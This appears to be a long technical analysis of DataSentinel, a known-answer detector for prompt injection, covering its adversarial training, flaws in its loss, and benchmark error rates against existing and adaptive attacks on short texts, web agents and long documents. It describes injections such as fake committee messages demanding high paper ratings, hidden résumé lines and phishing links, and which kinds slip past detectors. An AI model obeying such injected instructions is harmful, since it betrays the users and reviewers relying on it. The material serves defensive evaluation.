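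The same limit probably applies to DataSentinel. A shared separator is a realistic threat, since some attackers want text they can paste into any document. *Universal*, an attack that *PromptLocate* describes, optimises a separator to work between any target task and any injected task. But training only on shared separators never exposes the detector to one tailored to a single page. The comparison with images also suggests that the strength of the simulated attacker's search matters. Shafahi and colleagues found that a classifier trained against a weaker, one-step attack on each image classified only 51.0% of images correctly under the universal pattern. They point out that in the extreme case, where the attacker does nothing, adversarial training becomes ordinary training.

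### Settings and cost

| Setting | Default in DataSentinel |
|---|---|
| Detection LLM | Mistral-7B |
| Backend LLM during training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Training data | 500 summarisation tasks from Gigaword |
| Rounds | 3 |
| Inner steps per round (separator) | 10 |
| Outer steps per round (model weights) | 500 |
| Fine-tuning method | QLoRA |
| Training time | About 3 hours on one GPU |

Gigaword is a collection of news articles. In the version that researchers use for summarisation, the text is usually an article's opening sentence and the summary is its headline.

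With QLoRA, a developer can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. QLoRA stores the original weights at low precision, keeps them fixed, and trains a small set of additional weights. Because only the additional weights change, the developer can save each version of the detector as a small add-on file and return to an earlier one if a training run goes wrong.

Three hours on one card is little compute by the standards of language-model training, and the developer trains the detector only once, not for every text. Retraining it for a particular application is therefore practical. Developers have good reason to do so, because the 500 tasks in the published recipe are narrow in three ways.

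All the clean texts are news, which rarely contains instructions, so the clean-text term seldom trains the model to return the key when a text contains harmless ones. A recipe page or an email containing requests might look more like the contaminated training texts than the clean ones. A developer who expects such material should add it to the clean set, so that the clean-text term directly rewards the model for returning the key on it.

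With one injected task per round and three rounds, the detector is trained on only three injected tasks, all from summarisation. To detect a request to visit a website or send an email, it has to generalise from requests to summarise. It might manage this, because the model could already follow many kinds of instructions before fine-tuning, and the training may only make it more likely to follow them. But this is a hypothesis to test on other tasks, since the objective doesn't ensure it.

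The training texts are also short, which may matter when the detector has to read long documents.

*PromptLocate* shows that the detector's performance depends heavily on the texts used for fine-tuning. Its method divides a contaminated text into pieces and needs a detector that can judge each piece on its own, which the original DataSentinel did poorly. *PromptLocate* keeps the game and its objective but adds clean and contaminated pieces to the data for the outer problem. To make a contaminated piece, it joins the beginning of a clean text, cut off at a random point, to the beginning of an injected prompt. The model thus learns to omit the key even when part of the attacker's instruction is missing.

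A model fine-tuned with a single fixed key may also learn something about that key, as well as about injected prompts. A developer who wants to use a fresh key for every text should either draw a fresh key for every training example or check that the error rates stay the same with keys not used in training. Otherwise, fresh keys could make the detector worse, even though they seem safer.

### Changing the settings

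Liu and colleagues examined the effects of the number of rounds, the amount of training data, α, β and the numbers of inner and outer steps. They recommend more than 100 inner steps, although their own default is 10.

Ten steps is very few for greedy coordinate gradient. Each step replaces one token, so ten steps can replace at most ten tokens, and fewer if the algorithm revisits a position. If each round starts from a fresh string, the detector faces attacks that the search has barely improved. If the separator carries over between rounds, the replacements accumulate, as they did with the shared pattern on images, but three rounds still allow at most 30. Raising the number of steps to 100 would require ten times as much computation for the search, which is probably acceptable for a detector that will guard a real application. A developer who copies the default gets a weaker simulated attacker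 than the method's designers advise.

The objective also gives some indication of what to expect from each setting. The following table lists these expectations, which are deduced from the formulas, not measured. A developer can use them to diagnose a bad training run.

| Setting | Likely problem if too low | Likely problem if too high |
|---|---|---|
| α | The search finds separators that disarm the injected prompt, and the detector learns to flag harmless text | The search ignores the detector and finds attacks that it already catches |
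| β | The model withholds the key on clean text too | The model returns the key on contaminated text too |
| Inner steps | The detector trains against weak attacks | Training takes longer |
| Outer steps | The model doesn't adapt to the latest separator | The model overfits to one separator, and false alarms may rise |
| Rounds | The detector meets few separators and few injected tasks | Training takes longer, and false alarms may rise |
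| Training texts | The model learns peculiarities of a small sample | The developer spends more effort on collecting texts |

A high FPR after training could come from a low α, a low β, too many outer steps or a clean set that doesn't resemble the application's documents. To tell these causes apart, the developer can set aside some clean and contaminated texts before training and record the probability of the key on both after every few dozen updates. If the probability on clean text falls steadily during the outer steps, the two terms are poorly balanced. If it stays high on the reserved news texts but not on the application's documents, the training data are the more likely cause.

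### Withholding the key without doing the attacker's task

DataSentinel's loss trains the model to make the key less likely on contaminated text, but it has no term for what the model should produce instead. It therefore doesn't require the injected prompt to divert the model, although that is the idea behind the method. The attacker's desired response appears only in the term for the backend LLM, and that term doesn't affect the detector's weights.

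Suppose the contaminated text asks for the sentiment of a film review. The detection LLM might answer "negative", refuse to reply, write nonsense or print the key with its last two letters swapped. If the probability of the correct key is the same in each case, the loss is also the same, and the detector flags the text each time. The fine-tuned model answered "negative" in the example Liu and colleagues give, but one example can't show how often this happens.

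The difference matters because a model can reduce the loss in two ways. The intended way is to become more likely to follow instructions in the text. The other is to learn a feature that separates the contaminated training texts from the clean ones, and withhold the key whenever that feature is present. The model could use any of several features, because the contaminated texts contain a string of gibberish, change subject halfway through, always include the same kind of request, and are longer than the clean texts they were made from. A model that relied on any of these would be an ordinary classifier, with the presence or absence of the key as its output.

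Such a classifier could still be useful, but it would fail on different inputs. If it had learned to notice gibberish, it would miss a plainly worded instruction with no separator, which a detector that works through obedience should catch because the instruction itself diverts the model. The adversarial search helps to some extent because it changes the separator from round to round, making any single string a less reliable sign of injection. But it doesn't change the subject of the training texts or the type of injected task.

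A developer can check the detection LLM's outputs on contaminated texts for evidence of whether it is obeying the injected instructions or recognising a feature of the texts. If it usually gives the answer that the attacker asked for, it is probably obeying. If it mostly produces fragments or damaged keys, it has probably learned to recognise a feature. The developer can also try clean texts with that feature, such as a sentence followed by random characters or two unrelated news items joined together. If the model doesn't return the key on these, it is reacting to something other than an instruction.

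The defender could also replace −*L*(*x*′) in the objective with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the answer to the injected task. This would train the model directly to follow the injected instruction, for example by producing "negative" after the film review. However, it would require a correct answer for every injected task, which is easy to supply for sentiment classification but harder for an open-ended request. The model might also learn to answer questions in clean text.

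### The term without a lower bound

The ordinary loss on clean text can't go below zero, and it gets close to zero once the model returns the key almost every time. The negative loss on contaminated text has no lower bound, because each halving of the key's probability lowers the objective by another 0.69.

The objective can reward the wrong changes. In the worked example, the model returns the key with a probability of 0.85 on clean text and 0.05 on contaminated text. Suppose an update lowers these probabilities to 0.50 and 0.025. The loss rises by 0.53 on clean text and by 0.69 on contaminated text, so with β = 1 the objective improves by 0.16. Yet the FNR on such texts would fall only from 5% to 2.5%, while the FPR would rise from 15% to 50%. A larger β makes such an update less favorable, but for any fixed β, a sufficiently small probability on contaminated text would still offset the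 higher loss on clean text.

The same imbalance appears in the size of the updates. A language model gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. For one token of the key with probability *p*, both terms push on its score with a strength of 1 − *p*, in opposite directions. On clean text, *p* approaches 1 as training succeeds, so the push fades. In the example, it is 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 for the three tokens. On contaminated text, *p* approaches 0 as training succeeds, so the push grows towards its maximum. In the example, it is 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50. The contaminated-text term therefore keeps pushing on the weights at close to full strength, even for texts that the model already handles correctly. If the damage spreads and the key becomes less likely on clean text, the clean-text term pushes harder, but only after some damage has occurred.

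DataSentinel maximises the loss on the key when the text is contaminated, and research on *unlearning* suggests that this can damage the model. Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget part of its training data. A common method is gradient ascent, which maximises the loss on the text to be forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent tends to end in "catastrophic collapse", in which the model briefly forgets the chosen material, then quickly loses its other abilities and starts to write gibberish.

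Zhang and colleagues worked with Llama-2-7B-chat and a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update and then got much worse. Adding an ordinary loss on the material the model should keep, which corresponds to DataSentinel's clean-text term, didn't prevent this. A developer who uses gradient ascent therefore has to stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no regular pattern in when to stop.

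A detector has an easier task than an unlearned model. Gibberish after a contaminated text is harmless, because the output lacks the key and the text correctly fails the test. The model only needs to keep the ability to repeat a key when the text is clean. Liu and colleagues report that the trained detector is effective, so a full collapse can't have happened within their 1,500 updates. QLoRA may help prevent one, since it trains far fewer weights, and each new separator probably raises the probability of the key on contaminated text again, which makes the term useful again. Still, the number of outer steps is the main limit on the term. A developer who doubles that number to improve the detector may get more false alarms.

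Capping the term would be a more direct solution. Shafahi and colleagues capped the loss on each image to deal with a similar problem on the attacker's side, where a single badly misclassified image could dominate the average. A defender could cap the loss on each contaminated text in the same way. With a cap of 5, a text would stop affecting training once the probability of the key fell below about 0.7%, and the rest of the training would go to texts that the model still gets wrong.

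The loss that Zhang and colleagues propose weakens the push gradually as the unwanted output becomes less likely than it was before fine-tuning. Suppose the probability that a model returns the key on a contaminated text has fallen from 0.5 before training to 0.05. With the method's temperature parameter at 1, the push is then 18% as strong as under gradient ascent, and at a probability of 0.005 it is 2% as strong. In the experiments on invented authors, this loss, combined with a term for the material to be kept, was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors while preserving most of its usefulness. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also attributes the greater stability to the lower bound. Both works concern unlearning, so a developer who adds either limit to DataSentinel should compare the new detector with the original on the same clean and contaminated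 texts.

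## Checking the fine-tuned detector on short texts

A low training loss doesn't show that a detector works, and testing it on a few familiar attacks adds little evidence. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) says that a convincing test should cover many kinds of target and injected task, include both existing and adaptive attacks, and report the false positive and false negative rates separately.

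Some researchers report only the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random contaminated text a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A detector can rank texts perfectly and still misclassify many of them if its threshold is too high or too low. On exam questions, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 but missed 69% of the contaminated texts. Jia and colleagues didn't test DataSentinel, although all five of its designers worked on the study.

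### Seven tasks crossed into 49 pairs

The original evaluation of DataSentinel meets most of these requirements, and a developer can copy its design. Liu and colleagues used the seven language tasks from their earlier benchmark, each with its own public dataset. Every task served as both a target and an injected task, which gives 49 pairs. For each task, they drew 100 clean texts and 100 examples to inject.

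They then ran nine existing attacks. Seven can inject any task, so each produced 100 contaminated texts for every pair, or 34,300 altogether. The other two have fixed goals, one to make the application refuse to do its work and the other to extract the target instruction, so each produced 100 contaminated texts per target task. These added 1,400 texts, for a total of 35,700.

Testing all 49 pairs of tasks shows whether errors depend on the document, the attacker's request or a particular combination of the two. An average could hide a pair on which the detector fails almost completely, and such a pair appeared in the tests with adaptive attacks.

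The training and test data don't overlap. The detector was trained on news sentences from the training part of Gigaword, with a summarisation instruction that differs from all seven test instructions. Six of the seven test tasks were absent from training, and the separator that the simulated attacker found during training does not resemble those in the test attacks. The evaluation therefore tests whether a detector trained only on requests to summarise can catch other requests.

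The design is weaker on clean texts because it includes only 700. Collecting more would have been easy and would have given a more precise estimate of the FPR, which matters more than the FNR when attacks are rare. The 35,700 contaminated texts also provide less information than 35,700 independent texts would, because they reuse the same few hundred clean texts and injected prompts.

### Error rates against existing attacks

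DataSentinel flagged one of the 700 clean texts. That text came from the hate detection task, so the false positive rate was 1% on that task and zero on the other six. Liu and colleagues report a false negative rate of 7% or less for every attack, though their detailed tables show no rate above 2% for any of the 49 task pairs.

One false alarm in 700 is a rate of 0.14%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%. If 1% of incoming texts are contaminated and the detector catches them all, about 88% of its alarms are real at the lower rate and only 56% at the higher one. A developer would need to run the detector on several thousand clean texts from the application to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

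The next table compares DataSentinel with six other detectors. The FNRs are for NeuralExec, the optimised attack that worked best against an undefended backend LLM. Each cell gives the average over the seven tasks, with the range in brackets.

| Detector | FPR | FNR under NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on text embeddings | 28% (0–73%) | 27% (24–31%) |
| Mistral-7B, asked directly whether the text contains an injection | 95% (89–100%) | 26% (8–100%) |
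| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned as a classifier | 72% (10–98%) | 34% (20–55%) |
| The same classifier, trained by the minimax game | 53% (30–72%) | 29% (13–57%) |
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 87% (60–100%) | 0% |
| KAD | 7% (1–10%) | 9% (0–21%) |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% (0–1%) | 0.1% (0–1%) |

Prompt Guard missed no injections because it flagged nearly every text. Jia and colleagues found almost the same false positive rate for it, 89%, on texts from these seven tasks. KAD came second overall, and it had been the best detector in the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

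The simplest attack in the test adds an ordinary request to the end of a clean text, with no separator. DataSentinel missed at most 2% of these texts for any pair, so it can't be relying only on gibberish separators like those in its training texts.

These plain requests often failed against the undefended backend LLM. When the request was to classify sentiment, the backend scored 0.33 on the attacker's task, and 0.92 when given the same task alone. The detector thus caught many injected prompts that were too weak to divert the backend, which was the aim of its training. However, every contaminated text in the test also changes subject partway through, so the results don't show whether the detector reacts to the instruction or to the change of subject.

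### The known-answer format and the minimax game

DataSentinel combines a known-answer test with adversarial training, and either might explain its low error rates. The classifier trained by the minimax game, with the same optimisation settings as DataSentinel, helps to separate their effects. It learned to label a text as clean or contaminated instead of returning or omitting a key. Its false positive rate ranged from 30% to 72%, so adversarial training alone doesn't produce a usable detector.

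Liu and colleagues also trained a known-answer detector without the simulated attacker, using only the simplest attack, a plain request with no separator. With this version included, the average FPRs of the detectors that use Mistral-7B can be arranged in a grid.

| Training | Direct question or classifier | Known-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 7% |
| On a fixed attack | 72% | 1.3% |
| By the minimax game | 53% | 0.1% |

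Training reduces false alarms in both columns, but the known-answer format makes a larger difference in every row. This is probably because the off-the-shelf model already returns the key on 93% of clean texts, so training only has to improve a rule that mostly works. A classifier, by contrast, has to learn what "contaminated" means from a few hundred news sentences and one kind of attack.

The comparison is not quite fair to classifiers. The fine-tuned classifier flagged 55% of clean texts from Gigaword, the collection it was trained on, and the version trained by the game flagged 59%. A classifier that had learned its task should at least recognise clean text of the kind it was trained on, as the small embedding classifier did, with no false alarms on Gigaword. The fine-tuned classifier was trained on each text only about once, so it may have needed more training. The grid therefore supports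 the narrower conclusion that the known-answer format works much better with this little data and training.

### Other models and settings

A company that sells a detector to many developers can't train it against every customer's backend LLM. To simulate this, Liu and colleagues trained the detector with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the backend and then optimised the NeuralExec attack against four other models. The false negative rate was zero for OpenChat, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and 1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four are open models, so the result may not extend to much larger commercial ones.

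The choice of detection LLM made little difference. With Llama-2-7B in place of Mistral-7B, the FPR rose to 3%, and with Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was 1%. Even Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only 1 billion parameters, had an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 1%. The training apparently makes up for a disadvantage of small models. In the 2023 benchmark, they tended to be harder to divert than larger models, which might be expected to make them poor detectors.

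The small model is also faster. A query takes 0.7 seconds instead of 1.6, which is less than 5% of the time the backend LLM needs for a task. At the rental prices Liu and colleagues cite, fine-tuning the default detector costs about $0.90.

Both error rates were close to zero with more than two rounds of training and more than 400 training tasks. The weights α and β worked well over a broad range, and Liu and colleagues recommend setting both to 1.

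Extreme values of α had the effects the objective implies, with many false alarms below 0.001 and many misses above 1,000. For β, Liu and colleagues report many misses at very low values and many false alarms at very high ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because β is the weight on returning the key for clean text, and it may be an error in the write-up. A developer who changes β should measure both error rates rather than rely on the reported or expected effect.

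### Attackers who know the detector

The attacks so far were not designed with the detector in mind. Liu and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks, two written by hand and one optimised by an algorithm. In the optimised attack, the attacker knew more than most real attackers would: the weights of the detection LLM and the backend LLM, the target instruction, the template of the detection instruction and the length of the key. They could change the entire text but didn't know the key itself.

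The injected task was always sentiment analysis. The table gives the FNR under the optimised attack for KAD, for the version trained on a fixed attack, and for the full method.

| Target task | KAD | Trained on a fixed attack | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Natural language inference | 27% | 16% | 0% |
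| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |

Except on sentiment analysis, DataSentinel missed at most 6% of the texts, while KAD missed between 18% and 53%. DataSentinel also caught every text from the two hand-written attacks. The attacks were effective. On the texts optimised against DataSentinel, the backend LLM scored between 0.75 and 1.00 on the attacker's task.

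The middle column is the best evidence for including a simulated attacker in training. Fine-tuning on a fixed attack cut the average FPR from 7% to 1.3%, but under the optimised attack the resulting detector did worse than KAD on three of the seven target tasks, a weakness that tests on clean texts alone would not reveal. On grammar correction, one of the hand-written attacks got past the fine-tuned detector in 98% of cases, compared with 15% for KAD. The fine-tuned detector received twice as many updates as DataSentinel, so a shortage of training doesn't explain its weakness.

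A low FNR under one adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a low FNR under another. The test covered a single injected task, and Liu and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as future work. The conference's reviewers worried that the defence might become less effective as language models get better at following instructions. Choudhary and colleagues (2025) later found that an attacker who knows the scheme can reduce the detection rate to 1.5% or less.

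### Attacks that need no instruction

DataSentinel missed 87% of the adaptive attacks when the target task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis. In the other six rows, the attacker has to divert the backend LLM from its task, which requires an instruction in the text. When the application already classifies sentiment, the target instruction already has the LLM do the attacker's task, so the attacker only has to supply data that lead to the wrong answer.

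Misleading data contain no instruction that competes with the request to repeat the key, so the detection LLM returns the key and the text passes. Liu and colleagues point out that the attack then becomes an ordinary *adversarial example*, an input altered so that a model does its intended task but gets the answer wrong. Researchers have long found these hard to detect when the attacker knows the detector. The two hand-written attacks still included an instruction, and DataSentinel caught them on sentiment texts too.

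In the résumé example, a known-answer test may catch a hidden line telling the screening model to print "yes". An invented degree can have the same effect on the model's answer without containing any instruction. Applications that score, rank or moderate text are open to this kind of manipulation, and a low FNR on injected instructions does not protect them from it.

Question answering has the same weakness. In *PIArena*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted false information in passages that a model used to answer questions. The false answer appeared in 81% of cases with no defence and in 44% with DataSentinel. The detector caught more than its design would suggest, but it also reduced the share of correct answers on clean passages from 91% to 80%. It may therefore have caught some attacks only because it tends to flag these passages, whether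 or not they are clean. Geng and colleagues judged all the defences they tested ineffective against this attack, and suggest checking the content of the text instead of searching it for instructions. Liu and colleagues propose that a detector could also consider the quality of the writing.

### Injected tasks that fit the text

Later tests of DataSentinel ran the released detector on different data. Some of its designers took part, so the tests aren't fully independent. But their involvement makes the unfavorable results more credible, since they had no obvious reason to make the method look bad.

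In the original evaluation, the injected tasks were unrelated to the text around them. For example, a sentence from a film review might end with a request to check two other sentences for duplication. Geng and colleagues argue that real attackers choose requests that suit the document, so they had a language model write an injected task for each text. Each task tried to spread a phishing link, promote a product, falsely claim that the user's access had run out, or imitate a system failure.

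The test measured the attack success rate (ASR) with the detector in place. When the detector flagged a text, the application returned a refusal, so an attack could succeed only if the detector missed it. The ASR is therefore a lower bound on the false negative rate (FNR). In the table, "combined attack" means the strongest attack from the 2023 benchmark, and "plain request" means the injected task with nothing added. The first column gives the score on clean texts. Each cell shows the figure without a defence, then the figure with DataSentinel.

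| Dataset | Score on clean texts | ASR, combined attack | ASR, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 100% → 99% | 97% → 15% | 86% → 47% |
| Dolly, question answering | 99% → 98% | 95% → 18% | 92% → 53% |
| Dolly, information extraction | 100% → 100% | 94% → 17% | 84% → 49% |
| Dolly, summarisation | 99% → 98% | 96% → 15% | 92% → 54% |
| Natural Questions (retrieved passages) | 91% → 80% | 68% → 23% | 49% → 29% |
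| MS MARCO (retrieved passages) | 97% → 71% | 77% → 39% | 35% → 29% |
| HotpotQA (retrieved passages) | 94% → 93% | 70% → 26% | 50% → 37% |

On the first four datasets, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms but missed about half or more of the plain requests. In the original evaluation, it missed at most 2% of plain requests for any pair of tasks. The injected tasks are the most likely cause of the difference. A faulty installation doesn't explain it, because Geng and colleagues also ran the detector on the original seven-task benchmark, where it reduced the ASR from 44% to zero.

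Two explanations seem possible. The detector may have learned to detect a change of subject, which is obvious when a film review turns into a question about duplicate sentences but not when the request is about the same subject as the passage. Or a request to mention a product may interfere less with the instruction to repeat a key than a new task with its own data. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by injecting unrelated tasks into the same passages and comparing the FNRs, but Geng and colleagues didn't report such a test.

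The plain request also got past the detector more often than the combined attack on six of the seven datasets, even though it was less effective against the undefended model on all of them. KAD showed the same pattern with GPT-4 in 2023. Fine-tuning was meant to remove this pattern, but only partly did so with these prompts.

On MS MARCO, the score on clean inputs fell from 97% to 71%, which implies that the detector flagged roughly a quarter of them. The equivalent figure for Natural Questions is about 12%. Both false positive rates are far higher than any in the original evaluation.

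Geng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who couldn't see inside either model and could only observe the defended application's responses. The ASR was 78% to 84% on the first four datasets and 37% to 54% on the three with retrieved passages.

The results also weaken the case for the known-answer format. PIGuard, a classifier fine-tuned to detect injections, did at least as well as DataSentinel on all seven datasets, both on clean texts and against the two non-adaptive attacks. On SQuAD v2, for example, it reduced the ASR to zero for the combined attack and 15% for the plain request, with no loss on clean texts. The classifiers in the original comparison did badly, but a classifier trained on more suitable data can evidently compete. Neither detector was reliable against the adaptive attacker.

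### Web pages and agents

An AI agent that uses the web reads many short pieces of text, such as comments, messages and labels on a page. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 991 pieces written for attacks on such agents and 2,707 harmless pieces of the same kinds. Two people checked every malicious piece and found that 601 contained an explicit instruction.

DataSentinel flagged 18% of the malicious pieces. The average conceals large differences.

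| Malicious text | Number | Flagged by DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Web page text from the EIA attack, with an instruction | 62 | 98% |
| Web page text from the VPI attack | 114 | 86% |
| Emails and messages from VPI | 31 | 39% |
| Image captions with an instruction | 94 | 10% |
| Forum comments and issue reports | 84 | 0% |
| Text from pop-ups | 216 | 0% |
| Captions and page text without an instruction | 390 | 0% |

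The last row is expected, since the method looks for instructions. But even among the 601 pieces with an explicit instruction, the detector caught only about 30%. The DataSentinel paper concluded that the method stays effective as long as the contaminated text includes an injected instruction, which was true of the paper's seven tasks but isn't true here.

Some of the instructions that DataSentinel missed were clear enough for another model to detect. When asked directly whether a text contained a malicious instruction, GPT-4o caught 61% of the forum comments and issue reports, while DataSentinel caught none. GPT-4o flagged 28% of all the malicious pieces and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Mistral-7B had flagged 95% of clean texts when Liu and colleagues asked it a similar question, so the poor result for direct questioning in the original comparison reflects the model more than the approach.

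DataSentinel was trained only on requests for summaries, but that can't fully explain why it misses some requests for actions, such as clicking a button. It caught nearly all of the page text from EIA and most of that from VPI, and both attacks try to make an agent act.

KAD fared even worse in *WAInjectBench*. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the detection LLM, it flagged none of the 991 malicious texts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The model must have returned the key almost regardless of the text, though the reason isn't clear. In the original evaluation of DataSentinel, KAD with a Mistral model missed only about 9% of NeuralExec texts. Running a few obvious injections through a known-answer detector before using it would show whether they ever stop the model from returning the key.

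Geng and colleagues also tested DataSentinel in front of complete agents. It reduced the attack success rate from 29% to 2% on the InjecAgent tests, but only from 42% to 32% on AgentDojo, from 40% to 39% on AgentDyn, and from 37% to 25% on a set of 84 web pages from WASP. PIGuard did better on all four, with rates of 0%, 15%, 4% and 0%. These results don't include the detectors' false positive rates, so a developer can't tell from them how often an agent would stop in the middle of harmless work.

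### Legitimate instructions in the data

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, such as those a chatbot user adds to their own data. The test has no information about who wrote an instruction or whether the user wanted it. A detection LLM that follows instructions more readily may raise more of these false alarms.

As a remedy, they propose giving the detector more context, such as the chat history, instead of a single piece of text. The history might show that the user asked for the instruction to be there. They didn't test this, and it would require a different detection prompt and probably new training data. In many applications, it is simpler to keep the user's own messages separate and run the detector only on text from outside, such as web pages, emails and tool output.

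That would not help with outside text that contains harmless instructions, such as recipes or emails with requests. The original evaluation provides little evidence about such texts, since its clean data consist mainly of news sentences, reviews, social media posts and text messages. In *WAInjectBench*, the FPR was 0.5% on text from web pages, 2.0% on comments and issue reports, and 3.5% on emails and messages. Emails and issue reports often contain harmless requests, which may explain the higher rates, but the published figures don't identify the texts that the detector flagged.

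Even a rate of 2% can be too high for a page made up of many pieces. In *WAInjectBench*, the pages with comments or issue reports had 6.7 pieces of text each on average. If an agent abandons a page whenever the detector flags any piece of it, and the errors are independent, DataSentinel would stop the agent on

1 − (1 − 0.0199)^6.7 ≈ 13%

of harmless pages. Errors on the same page are probably not independent, so the real share may be lower. A developer should measure the FPR on whole pages, because that is the rate at which users will see the agent fail.

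## Error rates on long documents

DataSentinel's original tests used texts of a sentence or two, and later tests mostly used passages, messages and fragments of web pages. Many applications process much longer documents, such as scientific papers, which can exceed 10,000 tokens. On documents of this length, both known-answer detectors fail, mainly because they flag clean text.

### Four tasks with long documents

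Most of the evidence comes from LongPIBench (Liu and colleagues), whose four authors had all worked on DataSentinel. It uses four tasks in which someone could gain by misleading a model.

| Task | What the backend LLM produces | What the attacker wants | Source of the real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Strengths, weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 9 | A rating of 8 or 9 | Rejected submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference |
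| Résumé screening | A summary of the candidate and a verdict | The verdict "qualified" | Résumés from livecareer.com |
| Email summary | A summary of the thread and a draft reply | A link of the attacker's choice in the summary | Emails of the energy company Enron |
| Code review | Comments on a code change and a decision | Approval of the change | GitHub pull requests |

Each task also has 100 synthetic documents, which GPT-5 wrote in stages so that the parts of a long document would fit together. These documents are thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long, while most earlier benchmarks use documents of tens to a few hundred tokens.

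The detectors were tested on a single attack, in which the attacker impersonates somebody with authority. In a paper under review, the injected prompt is a message of about 130 words, supposedly from the conference's organising committee. In it, the attacker praises the work, demands a rating of 8 or 9, and warns that any other review will be invalid. The message makes up less than 2% of a 10,000-token paper. For the other tasks, the attacker impersonates a hiring manager, a senior engineer or a system administrator.

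Without a defense, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did what the attacker wanted with all the contaminated papers and résumés, 70% of the contaminated emails and 87% of the contaminated code changes. On clean documents, it produced the same outcomes at most 13% of the time. Contaminated documents that a detector misses are therefore likely to do harm.

### Reading the error rates

The table shows the results on the synthetic documents for six of the nine detectors. Each cell gives the FPR, then the FNR.

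| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DataSentinel | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 77% / 14% | 54% / 0% |
| PIShield | 0% / 34% | 0% / 45% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 13% |
| Attention Tracker | 43% / 3% | 35% / 0% | 43% / 21% | 23% / 19% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% / 62% | 0% / 42% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 37% |
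| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% / 0% | 41% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 73% / 5% |

KAD missed no attacks, but it also flagged all 400 clean documents. A program that flagged every document without reading it would have the same error rates, so KAD's FNR is misleading on its own. The detection LLM never returned the key on a clean document, so a missing key on a contaminated one doesn't show that the injected prompt had any effect.

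A simple calculation exposes such detectors. Take the share of contaminated documents that the detector flags, which is 1 − FNR, and subtract the share of clean documents that it flags, which is the FPR:

(1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Statisticians call this number Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose verdict doesn't depend on whether the document is contaminated. A detector that ignores the text and flags 30% of documents at random has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 70%, so J is 1 − 0.30 − 0.70 = 0. Flagging 90% at random changes both error rates but leaves J at 0.

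For KAD, J is 0 on all four tasks. On short texts, it was about 0.84 under the NeuralExec attack.

DataSentinel's J was almost 1 on short texts. On long documents it varies by task:

- 0 on papers
- 0.01 on résumés
- 0.09 on emails
- 0.46 on code changes

The value for emails comes from flagging 86% of the contaminated threads and 77% of the clean ones. Each rate is based on 100 documents, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance. The value for code changes is too large to be due to chance. DataSentinel returned the key on 46 of the 100 clean changes and on none of the contaminated ones, so the test still helped somewhat to distinguish them.

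A detector whose J is 0 also adds nothing when combined with another detector. If an application rejects only the documents that both KAD and PIShield flag, it rejects exactly the ones PIShield flags. If it rejects documents that either detector flags, it rejects every document.

J also has a weakness: it weights false alarms and misses equally, even though they don't matter equally when attacks are rare. On résumés, Attention Tracker has a J of 0.65 and PIShield 0.55. Suppose 100 of 10,000 résumés are contaminated. At the rates in the table, Attention Tracker catches all 100 but also flags 3,465 clean résumés, so about 3% of the résumés it flags are contaminated. PIShield catches only 55 but raises no false alarms, so most developers would prefer it despite its lower J.

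A J of 0.46 is of little use in practice. By the same calculation, if 100 of 10,000 code changes were contaminated, DataSentinel would flag 5,446 changes, of which 5,346 would be clean. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real, and a developer who refused every flagged change would block more than half of all clean changes.

Each zero in the table is based on 100 documents, and a detector that flags none of 100 clean documents could still have a true FPR of almost 4%. At that rate, PIShield would flag about 366 of the 9,900 clean code changes and catch 87 contaminated ones, so only about 19% of its alarms would be real. Sampling uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion about KAD, which flagged all 400 clean documents. That result implies a true FPR of at least 99% on documents like these.

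F1, another common measure, can hide the problem. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of attacks caught. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and contaminated documents, a detector that flags everything catches every attack, and half of its alarms are real. Its F1 is 0.67, which may make a useless detector look mediocre.

### Verdicts and the scores behind them

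When a detector flags every document, the only problem may be its threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives an example with DeFuse, a detector that scores short, overlapping passages and judges the whole document by the highest score. The test used slices of Hillary Clinton's emails, from 20 to 2,000 words long, with 500 clean and 500 contaminated slices at each length.

With the threshold fixed at 0.5, DeFuse flagged every clean slice at 2,000 words, and its F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Its AUC was still 0.998, which means that a contaminated slice almost always scored higher than a clean one, so a higher threshold would recover most of the lost performance. But to catch every contaminated slice, DeFuse would have to flag 30% of the clean ones, compared with 0.2% at 20 words.

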